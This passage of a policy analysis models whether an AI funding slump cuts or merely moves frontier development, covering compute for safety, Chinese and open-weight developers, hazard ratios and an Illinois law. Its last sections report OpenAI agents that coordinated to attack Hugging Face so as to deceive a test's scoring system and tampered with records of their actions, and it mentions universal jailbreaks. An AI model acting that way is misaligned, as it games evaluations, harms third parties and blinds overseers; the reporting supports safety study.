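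Taking the compute from research reduces hazard by about 25% more per unit moved than taking it from customers, because it also slows the lab down and gives safety researchers more time. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that will become free when the race ends. If customers could use at least 63.5% of all compute once the race ends, Gan finds that less is lost by taking the compute from them now. If they could use less than that, some should come from research as well.

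The answer also depends on how much of a developer's compute already goes to research, because the larger that share is, the less research is delayed by losing each percentage point. Once the share passes about 64%, a developer gives up less by taking compute from research than from customers, however much customers could use later. Gan infers from Anthropic's accounts that at least 62% of its spending on compute went to something other than paying customers in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026. Some of that went to free users and the company's own everyday use, so research's share may still be below 64%.

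This model leaves out the lab's finances and gives the lab no aims of its own. But a shortage of money would clearly affect where a real developer got compute for safety work. Customers bring in cash and research uses it up, so a developer short of cash would rather take compute from research. In Gan's scenario, this also lowers risk more than taking it from customers. If customers left in a slump, a developer could give the chips that had served them to safety researchers without losing any sales. But it might prefer to stop renting those chips, unless a contract obliged it to pay for them anyway.

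### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (making AI act in line with human values and intentions). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the start of training moved from November to January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders.

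Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind, so a six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

Anthropic made the decision before announcing it, though the announcement came eleven days after the company's record listing, which makes the decision look like something only a rich company would do. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, points out that the share prospectus of 26 October already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a lead of several months by doing so. It was not short of money then either, having raised $65 billion in May.

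The same article questions how much Anthropic has given up. Outsiders never saw the original start date and won't be able to check the new one, and the company kept releasing products on schedule. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

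A delay of this kind may need little cash. Gan quotes Anthropic as saying that its compute is a single pool it can direct to research or to customers, and notes that demand has usually exceeded supply. Anthropic can therefore earn money during the delay by using some of its training chips to serve customers. The larger risk is that customers leave for a rival's newer model, but Anthropic has the reserves to survive that.

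Anthropic also waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. The wait costs very little money, but it delays the help that the new model would give Anthropic's researchers. A developer in financial trouble could afford the rule, but might be tempted to drop it if a rival were two weeks ahead.

OpenAI acted under more pressure. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August the company paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment. One part of the pause lasted two weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that new monitoring added about a fifth to the compute OpenAI needed, and that Anthropic saw no reason to pause at the time. OpenAI has also said it is shifting 5 to 10% of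 its compute to safety.

In Gan's scenario, taking 5 to 10% of all compute away from research would delay the end of the 18 months by only two and a half to five and a half weeks. Monitoring could take more compute than that. If it added a fifth to the compute needed for everything OpenAI does, it would use up nearly three months of compute growth at the recent rate of 2.2-fold a year, or more than five months if a slump cut the rate to 1.5-fold. OpenAI wouldn't necessarily fall further behind its rivals, because their growth would slow too, but managers looking for savings would notice how much compute the monitoring used.

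OpenAI took these steps while losing far more money than Anthropic, so a developer doesn't need profits to pause. But OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash, and it was responding to an emergency that its staff and the public could see. No frontier developer has yet been down to its last few months of cash and had to choose between safety work and survival.

If money runs short, developers are most likely to keep the safety measures that also protect their business. A developer has commercial reasons to stop thieves from copying its models and to stop its agents from attacking other companies. Voluntary delays and research that may take years to pay off have much less commercial value, and the experience of airlines and factories suggests that they would be cut first. Google and Meta could continue to pay for both out of their other income, so their decisions probably depend more on how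 much they stand to gain from AI than on how much they have to spend.

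## How much development would move to other developers?

If one frontier developer lost its backers, rivals would probably take over most of its chips within a year or two, along with many of its researchers and customers. If investors turned away from the whole industry, much less development would move, because rivals would be short of money too. Chinese developers might not be able to fill the gap either, because China's technology companies spend only about a sixth as much as American ones on chips and data centres, and many Chinese developers are finding it hard to raise money.

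### How the work moves

Customers can change developers within days. The new developer earns more and can spend the extra revenue on training, but it first needs spare chips to serve the new customers. Customers may also switch to open models, which anyone can download and run. *China's AI Sector Faces Funding Challenges Amid Growing Competition* (China Money Network, 2026) gives one count in which Chinese models, many of them open, handle more than half of token traffic (the text that AI models read and write), up from 1.2% in 2024. The developers of open models may earn little from this traffic, because a customer can run an open model through another company and pay its developer nothing. The developer then gets no extra money for its next training run.

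Researchers who lose their jobs need an employer with money for salaries and chips for experiments. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had plenty of both when they hired the leading staff of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI. A government laboratory doing classified work could hire few foreigners, because most of them can't get a security clearance. In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose predicted that a legal pause would drive the least safety-conscious researchers to laboratories in countries that had not paused, working remotely if necessary, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. A slump in investment would not ban research in anyone's own country, so researchers would have less reason to leave than under a pause, unless only foreign laboratories were still hiring.

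When a developer gives up rented chips, their owner can offer them to someone else at a lower price. A rival that buys a whole data centre also gets its power connection and permits, which can otherwise take years. The rival still needs cash, and a Chinese buyer also has to get round American export controls. Sellers on Goofish, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, want nearly $3 million for an Nvidia DGX B300 server, about eight times the American price, according to UDN's *屋漏偏逢連夜雨 紐時：大陸發展AI雄心正遭遇資金困境*, which relays a New York Times report. Such a large price difference suggests the controls keep most chips out, although smugglers get some through. A glut of cheap chips in America would therefore help Chinese developers much less than American ones.

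There is no such glut yet. In October 2026, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that the rent for Nvidia's H200 chip had risen 160% since January, and that even six-year-old chips cost more to rent than in January. In the last week of November, after the worst of the sell-off, rents rose for three of Nvidia's main chips and fell 5.7% for a fourth, the B300, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). In China, customers took 384 H200 servers within about a week in October, according to the market-data company SMM. If a developer gave up its chips now, somebody else would probably rent them quickly.

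Investors who lose faith in one developer can back another. Some may have done so in November, when Anthropic raised far more than OpenAI was seeking. But the rival still has to buy chips with the money, and while memory chips remain scarce, part of it would only push up prices.

A government can also fund work that investors have abandoned. But it needs chips and researchers as much as a company does, and it usually takes longer to set up a programme than a company takes to rent a data centre.

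### How many of the chips others would take

When a buyer leaves a market, the price falls, so other buyers purchase more and manufacturers produce less. Two elasticities determine how much of the abandoned supply goes to other buyers. The elasticity of demand, *e_d*, is the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases when the price falls by 1%. The elasticity of supply, *e_s*, is the percentage by which manufacturers cut their output in response to the same fall.

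Suppose a developer gives up 5% of all the AI chips on the market. The price falls by *x*%, until the extra purchases and the cuts in output add up to the 5% it gave up:

*e_d* × *x* + *e_s* × *x* = 5

Other buyers take *e_d* × *x*, so their share of what the developer gave up is

*e_d* ÷ (*e_d* + *e_s*)

When *e_d* is 1, buyers spend roughly the same amount whatever the price. In that case, if manufacturers can hardly change their output (*e_s* = 0.25), the price falls by 4% and other buyers take four of the five percentage points the developer gave up, a share of 0.8. If manufacturers can adjust easily (*e_s* = 2), the price falls by only 1.7%, other buyers take a share of 0.33, and manufacturers don't make the rest of the chips.

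These elasticities are illustrative rather than measured, but the share seems to depend on how long a developer is absent. For the first year or two, manufacturers still have orders to fill, so the share is probably nearer 0.8. Over a longer period they can cancel new factories, so the share should fall towards 0.33.

The formula measures chips, but not all chips are used for development. If the developer that left used half its chips for research and the new users used only a quarter of theirs that way, then new users who took over 0.8 of the chips would replace only 0.4 of the chips used for research. Some new users might be banks or drug companies that train no frontier models.

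### When all investors retreat together

The formula assumes that the other buyers have as much money as before. That is reasonable when one company loses its backers because of a scandal or a bad product. In a general slump, many of the other buyers have lost money too, and only those that still have it can increase their purchases. If those buyers make up a share *m* of the market, a 1% fall in price adds only *m* × *e_d* percent to total demand, and the displaced share becomes

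*m* × *e_d* ÷ (*m* × *e_d* + *e_s*)

With *e_d* = 1, this gives:

| Share of the market that still has money | Displaced share when output is nearly fixed | Displaced share when output can adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100% (one small developer leaves) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 80% (one very large buyer leaves) | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| 50% (companies that depend on loans drop out) | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 15% (only Chinese companies still have money) | 0.38 | 0.07 |

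In the last case, the original formula would therefore overstate displacement about twofold if output is nearly fixed and almost fivefold if it can adjust. To cancel the reduction in risk, the new developers would have to be about 2.7 times as hazardous as the old ones at a displacement rate of 0.38, and about 14 times as hazardous at 0.07.

Even if little development moves to other developers, the total may not fall much. If every buyer's budget fell by 20% while chip output was nearly fixed, chips would become about 16% cheaper and buyers would still get 96% as many. Hardly any work would move, because the same developers would have almost as many chips as before. If output could adjust, the number of chips sold would fall by 14%. A general slump would therefore have to outlast manufacturers' existing orders before it reduced the supply of computing much.

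The current sell-off has hurt some companies far more than others. Mint's *2 things that could hit the brakes on the AI boom* reports that the chief executive of Nebius, a small cloud company, described some sources of capital as "temporarily closed". But Microsoft sold $25 billion of debt, its first such sale since 2017, and Oracle raised $20 billion from new debt and shares. Some data centres may therefore pass from small cloud companies to large ones. That would change who owns the chips but not necessarily who trains models on them, since both kinds of company rent chips to frontier developers.

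The losses could still spread through shared investors. CNA reports that shares in SoftBank, a large OpenAI shareholder, fell 14% in one day in late November and had lost more than 40% over the year. An investor that has lost that much has less to invest in any developer, including OpenAI's rivals.

Mint also suggests that scarce capital and local opposition to data centres could act as "arms control" for the large cloud companies, by making them all spend less than they might have. If each company spends heavily mainly because the others do, a cut by one allows the rest to cut too. The labs in Li Gan's race model can react in the same way. The formula leaves out this effect, which is the opposite of displacement, because it holds the other buyers' ambitions fixed.

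### Are Chinese developers insulated?

A year ago, Chinese companies looked well protected from a downturn. In December 2025 UBS estimated that China's big cloud companies were spending 50% of their operating cash flow on capital expenditure, compared with 71% in the United States, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*. UBS also found no sign of circular financing, in which companies invest in their own customers. In September, Cytera (2026) still thought that China might weather a downturn better, in *The AI Financial Fault Line*. When American shares plunged on 5 November, Hong Kong's main technology index rose 5.6%, according to IBTimes Australia's *China Tech Stocks Surge as Wall Street's $3 Trillion AI Rout Deepens*.

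The protection did not last. Yu and Hsu's *China's $1.7 trillion AI rout* reports that by 22 November the same index had fallen to a two-year low, and three Chinese technology indexes had together lost $1.7 trillion since the end of June. Much of that fall came before American shares peaked in October, so the American sell-off can't have started it, and Chinese developers were already short of willing investors when the American slump began. Shares in Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, have fallen more than 85% from their June peak, and China's regulator has reportedly told banks informally to pause new listings, according to The Straits Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026).

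Chinese AI spending has held up better than share prices. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that Chinese AI capital expenditure will double to $139 billion in 2026 and exceed $193 billion in 2027. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Moody's expects Chinese spending of $140 billion to $165 billion a year, compared with more than $785 billion in 2026 for the six largest American cloud companies. If those six cut their spending by a fifth, or about $157 billion, Chinese companies would have to roughly double their own spending to replace it.

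They would struggle to pay for that. Chinese AI labs earn less than 8% of what the country's largest technology companies are spending, and UDN reports that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all have negative cash flow. According to The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, Alibaba's capital expenditure rose 75% in the second quarter while its net profit fell 75%, and it later sold about $10.2 billion of shares to pay for more AI. ByteDance plans to spend up to $70 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. The full $70 billion would be about half of Rhodium Group's total.

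Among the smaller developers, the best known can still raise money. The Straits Times reports that in October DeepSeek was close to securing at least 80 billion yuan (about $12 billion), well above its target of 50 billion yuan. That is about a tenth of what Anthropic received in November. In *China's AI financing gap*, Stan (2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models".

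The Chinese government could make up some of the difference. State capital can pay for long-term projects such as data centres and power grids, according to The Bamboo Works. Young AI companies have a harder time getting state money, because government funds prefer more established start-ups and state banks are struggling to keep up their lending to technology companies, according to China Money Network. That could change quickly if Beijing treated frontier AI as a national emergency, but China would still need the chips.

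In mid-2026 American companies had computing power equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Chinese companies had the equivalent of about 2.6 million, according to Epoch AI figures that UDN cites. About a third of the chips that China's technology companies used in the first half of the year were Nvidia's, 29% were Huawei's and 22% were from the Chinese chip designer Cambricon, according to a Nomura report that Yu and Hsu cite. Nvidia has since announced that it will stop exporting to China. Chinese developers have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries, but in November the American government published draft rules that would block this. Tencent has warned that a shortage of chips could delay its next model.

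But a slump in America could loosen these controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes two options for American policy: bargaining with China over technology, or enforcing the limits on chips and computing more strictly. Chip makers that had lost American customers would have more reason to lobby for sales to China. If they succeeded, Chinese developers could buy some of the chips that American developers no longer bought, and the 15% row of the table would be a fair guide to displacement to China. With strict controls, displacement to China would be smaller.

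### Gulf funds and other governments

Gulf governments earn much of their money from oil and gas, so they would still have plenty to spend if AI shares fell. So far they have mostly backed American developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic. If these funds invested during a slump, they would probably help the same developers carry on, so less work would stop and little would move to other developers.

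Gulf states would need American permission to import the chips for their own frontier models. In November 2025 the US Department of Commerce allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each, less than an eighth of what Oracle delivered in the summer of 2026. The US government could approve more, or refuse if it saw a Gulf developer as a rival.

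European programmes have fewer problems with export controls but much less money. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large public computing centres. CoreWeave alone plans to spend at least $37 billion in 2026, and many users would share the public centres.

### Would rivals simply continue?

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America can't slow AI development "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). There is good evidence for his prediction. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) found no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down. It also cites a Stanford University figure that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. The United States and China have since set up a dialogue on AI, but neither has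 promised to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

If American developers cut back and Chinese developers merely continue as planned, no development has moved to China. Suppose American developers do 100 units of work a year and Chinese developers do 15. If the Americans cut their work to 80 units and the Chinese don't change theirs, the total falls by the full 20 units, from 115 to 95, and the displacement rate is zero. China's relative position still improves, which may matter a great deal for who leads and how dangerous the leader is.

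Development would move to China only if Chinese developers did more than they had planned. Belrose expected that under a legal pause, other governments would increase their investment to leap ahead while they had the chance. The Chinese government might see an American slump as a similar opportunity, or it might conclude that American investors had been right to doubt the returns.

Less development would move to China if Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, because a slowdown in America would then slow China too. Bessent also told Congress that Chinese models "distill from the US models", meaning that they are trained on the American models' answers, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* reports that American agencies accuse Alibaba, DeepSeek,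 Moonshot and others of extracting billions of tokens from American models in this way. Chinese developers do original research as well, so an American slowdown wouldn't stop them, but they would have fewer advanced models to learn from.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also opposes a coordinated slowdown, but for a different reason. He thinks each developer can take whatever time it needs to proceed safely, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). In Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he points out that Meta delayed its Muse agent for several months without asking its rivals to wait. This implies that a developer can slow down even if its rivals continue. Meta could nevertheless afford to hire some of a failed rival's researchers and take over some of its chips. How much development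 moved to Meta would then depend on how it used the chips, and Zuckerberg says most computing power should go to serving people.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous writer DMMF questioned the common assumption that China would build human-level AI if Western developers stopped, citing China's trouble in obtaining chips, its record in cutting-edge research, and the threat that powerful AI might pose to the ruling party. The doubts about research now look too strong, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models in the summer of 2026. The doubts about chips have held up better. By late November, none of the ten most advanced models in the Artificial Analysis index was Chinese, and Yu and Hsu expect the new American rules to hold Chinese developers back further. One reply argued that the answer depends on the time allowed, since China very likely couldn't build human-level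 AI alone in a year but probably could in a century. A slump of two or three years would give China little time to build the chip factories it lacks.

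## Would the work move to more dangerous and less visible developers?

Most of the developers that could take over abandoned work are probably more dangerous per unit of development than OpenAI or Anthropic, though probably two or three times as dangerous rather than ten. If they are twice as dangerous, risk still falls as long as they take over less than half of the abandoned work, or less than a third if they are three times as dangerous. Many of them would also be harder to monitor, partly because the new American safety laws apply mainly to developers with large revenues.

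### The break-even condition

Risk falls only if the work that moves adds less risk than the original developer's cut removes. If *d* is the displacement rate, *h*₁ the original developer's hazard per unit and *h*₂ the hazard per unit of the developers that take over, this means

*d* < *h*₁ ÷ *h*₂

Whether a cut in investment raises or lowers risk does not depend on the size of the cut. At a displacement rate of 0.4, risk falls if the new developers are twice as dangerous as the original ones and rises if they are three times as dangerous.

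When work moves to several developers, the risk added back is the sum of each one's share of the work multiplied by its hazard. Suppose half of a developer's work reappears elsewhere. Large American companies, 1.2 times as hazardous as the original developer, take 40% of the original work. Open-model groups, three times as hazardous, take 8%, and a secret state programme, ten times as hazardous, takes 2%. Together they add back 0.48 + 0.24 + 0.20 = 0.92 of the risk removed, so risk falls slightly. The open-model groups and the secret programme take only a fifth of the displaced work but add almost half of the risk, so a small amount of work moving to very dangerous developers can matter as much as a large amount moving to fairly careful ones.

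### When the new developers are months behind

The condition adds up risk over all development, but the risk of loss of control may depend far more on the most capable system in the world than on the total amount of development. If so, work that moves to a developer six months behind may add little risk, because that developer mostly repeats what the leader has already done.

If rivals carry on as before, a leader that stops can delay a dangerous system by no more than its lead over the closest rival. Suppose the leader would build the system in 24 months and its closest rival is six months behind. If the leader stops, the rival still builds it after 30 months. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

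The risk of misuse depends on a different date, when a dangerous ability becomes available without working safeguards. Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can run the model and remove its safeguards. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far such models trail closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI had released in June. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

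AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got similar results. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability matched that of an OpenAI model released six months earlier. Epoch AI estimated that the best open models of early 2026 lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. Its *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate for hacking, based on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

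| What was compared | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 months | CAISI |
| Overall ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Overall ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI's four-month estimate corresponds to 8 points on its capability index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by about that much, and OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't train on, as on public ones. But AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimate what open models can do, because it made no special effort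 to get the best performance out of them.

Models months behind the frontier can still do damage. Epoch AI's researchers reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses. A slump could shorten it. Suppose closed developers reach some dangerous hacking ability in month 24 and an open model matches it in month 30. If a slump delays the closed developers by five months and doesn't affect the open ones, defenders have one month to prepare instead of six. Attackers would still get the ability in month 30, but defenders would be less ready. Open-weight developers would probably slow down too, since many are short of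 money and some train on the outputs of closed models.

### How much more dangerous are the likely recipients?

Nobody has measured hazard per unit, but we can estimate rough ranges from what is known about safeguards. If a closed developer's safeguards stop a share *s* of the misuse that would otherwise happen, publishing the same model without them multiplies misuse by 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). That factor is 2 if the safeguards stop half of the misuse and 5 if they stop 80%.

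If misuse and loss of control each make up half of a leading closed developer's hazard, and publishing the weights affects only misuse, an open-weight developer at the same level of capability would be between 1.5 and 3 times as hazardous.

Tests of Chinese open models suggest that even their original safeguards are weak. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but never refused when asked to develop an attack step by step. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. Its developer, Z.AI, had published no results of its own on safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught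 the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. When AISI and CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, it helped with hacking operations without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Attackers can get round the safeguards on closed models too. The Next Web reports that when another non-profit, Far.ai, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro (from Google) and Grok 4.5 (from xAI), it discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards on many subjects. A skilled attacker may therefore gain less from open weights than the refusal rates suggest. But the developer of a closed model can repair it, watch for suspicious use and ban users, whereas nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

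Open weights also have some safety benefits. CAISI didn't need Z.AI's permission to test GLM-5.2, because it could download the model and run it on its own servers. Hugging Face used the same model to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Outsiders can examine an open model more closely than a closed one after release, but they learn no more about how its developer trained it or what the developer plans to build next.

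Chinese companies that keep their weights private can still monitor their users, so they are probably less hazardous than the open-weight developers. Hajdari writes that Chinese companies' models must pass a government review before release, but that the rules don't cover later changes and many Chinese developers lack the computing power for extensive safety training. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher quoted by The Next Web, says Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. A range of 1 to 2.5 seems reasonable.

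For the large listed American companies, the range is more like 1 to 2. They have to follow the same state laws as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google's safety grade from the Future of Life Institute was only slightly lower than theirs. Meta and xAI got lower grades, so the range goes up to 2.

A company that keeps its best models for internal use exposes them to few people who could misuse them, but its own staff might lose control of a model that no outsider has examined. If the two risks start out equal and misuse disappears, the total hazard halves if the risk of losing control doesn't change, stays the same if that risk doubles, and doubles if it quadruples.

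The risk from a secret state programme is the hardest to estimate. A government can vet its staff and keep its computers off the internet, but it may want AI for weapons, and it has no reason to invite outside evaluators. Secrecy adds a risk of war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rival states may misjudge each other's strength and fight because both expect to win. The paper also says China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, so work abandoned in America might not go to a secret Chinese programme.

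| Who takes over the work | What outsiders can learn | Hazard compared with OpenAI or Anthropic | Risk falls if the displacement rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large listed American companies | Fairly much | 1 to 2 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Chinese companies with closed models | Little about safety | 1 to 2.5 times | 0.4 to 1 |
| Open-weight developers | Much after release, little before | 1.5 to 3 times | 0.33 to 0.67 |
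| Companies that use their best models only internally | Very little | 0.5 to 2 times | 0.5 or any rate |
| Secret state programmes | Almost nothing | 0.5 to 5 times or more | 0.2 or less, or any rate |

These ranges are judgements, and they depend heavily on how the hazard is split between misuse and loss of control. If misuse made up 90% of the hazard, open-weight developers would be 1.9 to 4.6 times as hazardous.

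In the table, the failure of a single company looks riskier than a general slump. If one developer failed and rivals picked up 80% of its work, risk would rise if those rivals were more than 1.25 times as hazardous as the failed developer, and a company like Meta might well be. In a general slump, the displacement rate is probably much lower. Even at a rate of 0.38, open-weight developers would cancel the reduction in risk only if they were near the top of their hazard range.

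### How developers drop out of the law's reach

Laws can make a developer's work visible even if the developer would rather keep it private. In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally Senate Bill 315) covers any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with any companies that control them or that they control, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

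| Duty under the Illinois law | Large frontier developers | Smaller frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it (from 2028) | Yes | No |
| Pay for an independent audit every year (from 2028) | Yes | No |
| Send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use | Yes | No |
| Publish a summary of catastrophic risks with each new model | Yes | No |
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
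| Report serious safety incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Yes |

A slump could exempt a developer from audits. Suppose a company's revenue falls from $600 million in 2028 to $400 million in 2029. In 2030 it would no longer count as large, so it wouldn't need an audit, even if it had just trained its most dangerous model. A new company founded by researchers from a failed developer might have no revenue, so it wouldn't need an audit either. It could still raise billions of dollars, as Safe Superintelligence did before selling anything.

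However, a struggling developer would stay under the stricter rules if a large company bought or merged with it, because that company's revenue would count too. California and New York use the same $500 million threshold, according to Skadden, so a developer whose revenue fell below it would escape the stricter duties in all three states.

Z.AI, by contrast, has never been above the threshold. CAISI puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million and says revenue has doubled every year since 2022. At that rate, Z.AI would pass $500 million in 2028 and count as large from 2029. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the law covers any developer whose models people in the state can use, including foreign ones. Enforcing it against a Beijing company that gives its models away would be much harder.

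Z.AI may also fall outside the law because its models use too little computing. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese developers trained several leading open models of late 2025 and January 2026 with between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, around a twentieth of the legal threshold. One of them, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index with about an eleventh of the computing, although the estimate of GPT-5's computing is speculative. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today would need only about 10²⁵ in two years. A slump that slowed the growth of training runs but not the improvement of algorithms would therefore leave more models with dangerous capabilities below the threshold.

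Only a handful of models exceed the limit now, but Crowell cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Those projections would be too high if developers could no longer afford larger training runs. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further laws.

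The Illinois law does not cover government programmes, because it applies only to non-governmental bodies and excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. It covers internal models only in part. A large developer must send the state confidential summaries of the risks these models pose, normally every three months, but it has to publish a report only when it releases a model to others. A smaller developer that never releases its model has to report little except serious incidents.

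The White House's voluntary framework provides for checking some closed frontier models for hacking risks, but The Next Web reports that it does not yet cover open models.

### What visible developers got wrong in 2026

OpenAI, one of the most closely watched AI developers, had the year's best-known safety failure. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that an unreleased research model led the July attack, and that OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until about a week after the break-in. The agents had been taking a hacking test without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public products. About 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

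Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that the staff on duty decided to let the test continue. Outside evaluators and published safety policies did not prevent this.

The attack is a reason to think OpenAI is more dangerous than previously estimated. If OpenAI were twice as dangerous as previously thought and other developers were no worse, their danger relative to OpenAI's would be half the earlier estimate, and more work could move to them before total risk rose. But the attack may also be a reason to raise the estimate for developers that run similar tests with even less monitoring. Their failures are less likely to become public, so a count of known incidents makes more open companies look worse.

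Visibility made it possible to study what went wrong. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July and later brought in METR and another independent research organisation, Redwood Research, to examine the models' behaviour. Forlini reports that the two organisations received about 1,300 records of the agents' activity, including their written reasoning. The researchers found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to deceive the automatic scoring system. Many news reports had said the agents were looking for the answers to the test, but the researchers found that the agents could already produce them. Other developers can use the finding about the agents' motive to design safer tests.

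This access was voluntary and limited. OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July, although the events leading up to the attack had begun in May. Its own report also left out the instructions it had given the agents. The disclosures still had effects outside the company. Hajdari reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the American government to help pace the industry after they learned of the attack.

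The Illinois law alone might not have revealed the attack. Loss of control of a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Deception of the developer can also count if it points to a much higher catastrophic risk, and METR and Redwood found that the agents had tampered with the records of their own actions. But the 72-hour reporting period begins only when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened, and OpenAI took about a week to discover the attack.

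Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its agents were behind it. A victim can therefore reveal an attack by even a secretive developer's agents, but it may never learn where the attack came from without that developer's records.

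## How can reduced development be told from displaced development?

Telling reduced development from displaced development requires knowing how much other developers would have built if nobody had cut back, which can't be observed. Researchers in other fields estimate what would have happened otherwise by finding a sudden outside change and comparing the people it affected with similar people it didn't affect. The evidence from autumn 2026 can't yet settle the question for AI, mainly because no large developer has clearly cut its development for lack of money.

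### What nobody can observe

Outsiders can often see what a shrinking developer stops doing. It cancels a training run, lays off researchers or gives up a data centre. But the displacement rate also depends on two things that never happened: what the developer would have done with more money, and what its rivals would have done if it had carried on. The rate is

(rivals' actual work − rivals' expected work) ÷ (developer's expected work − developer's actual work)

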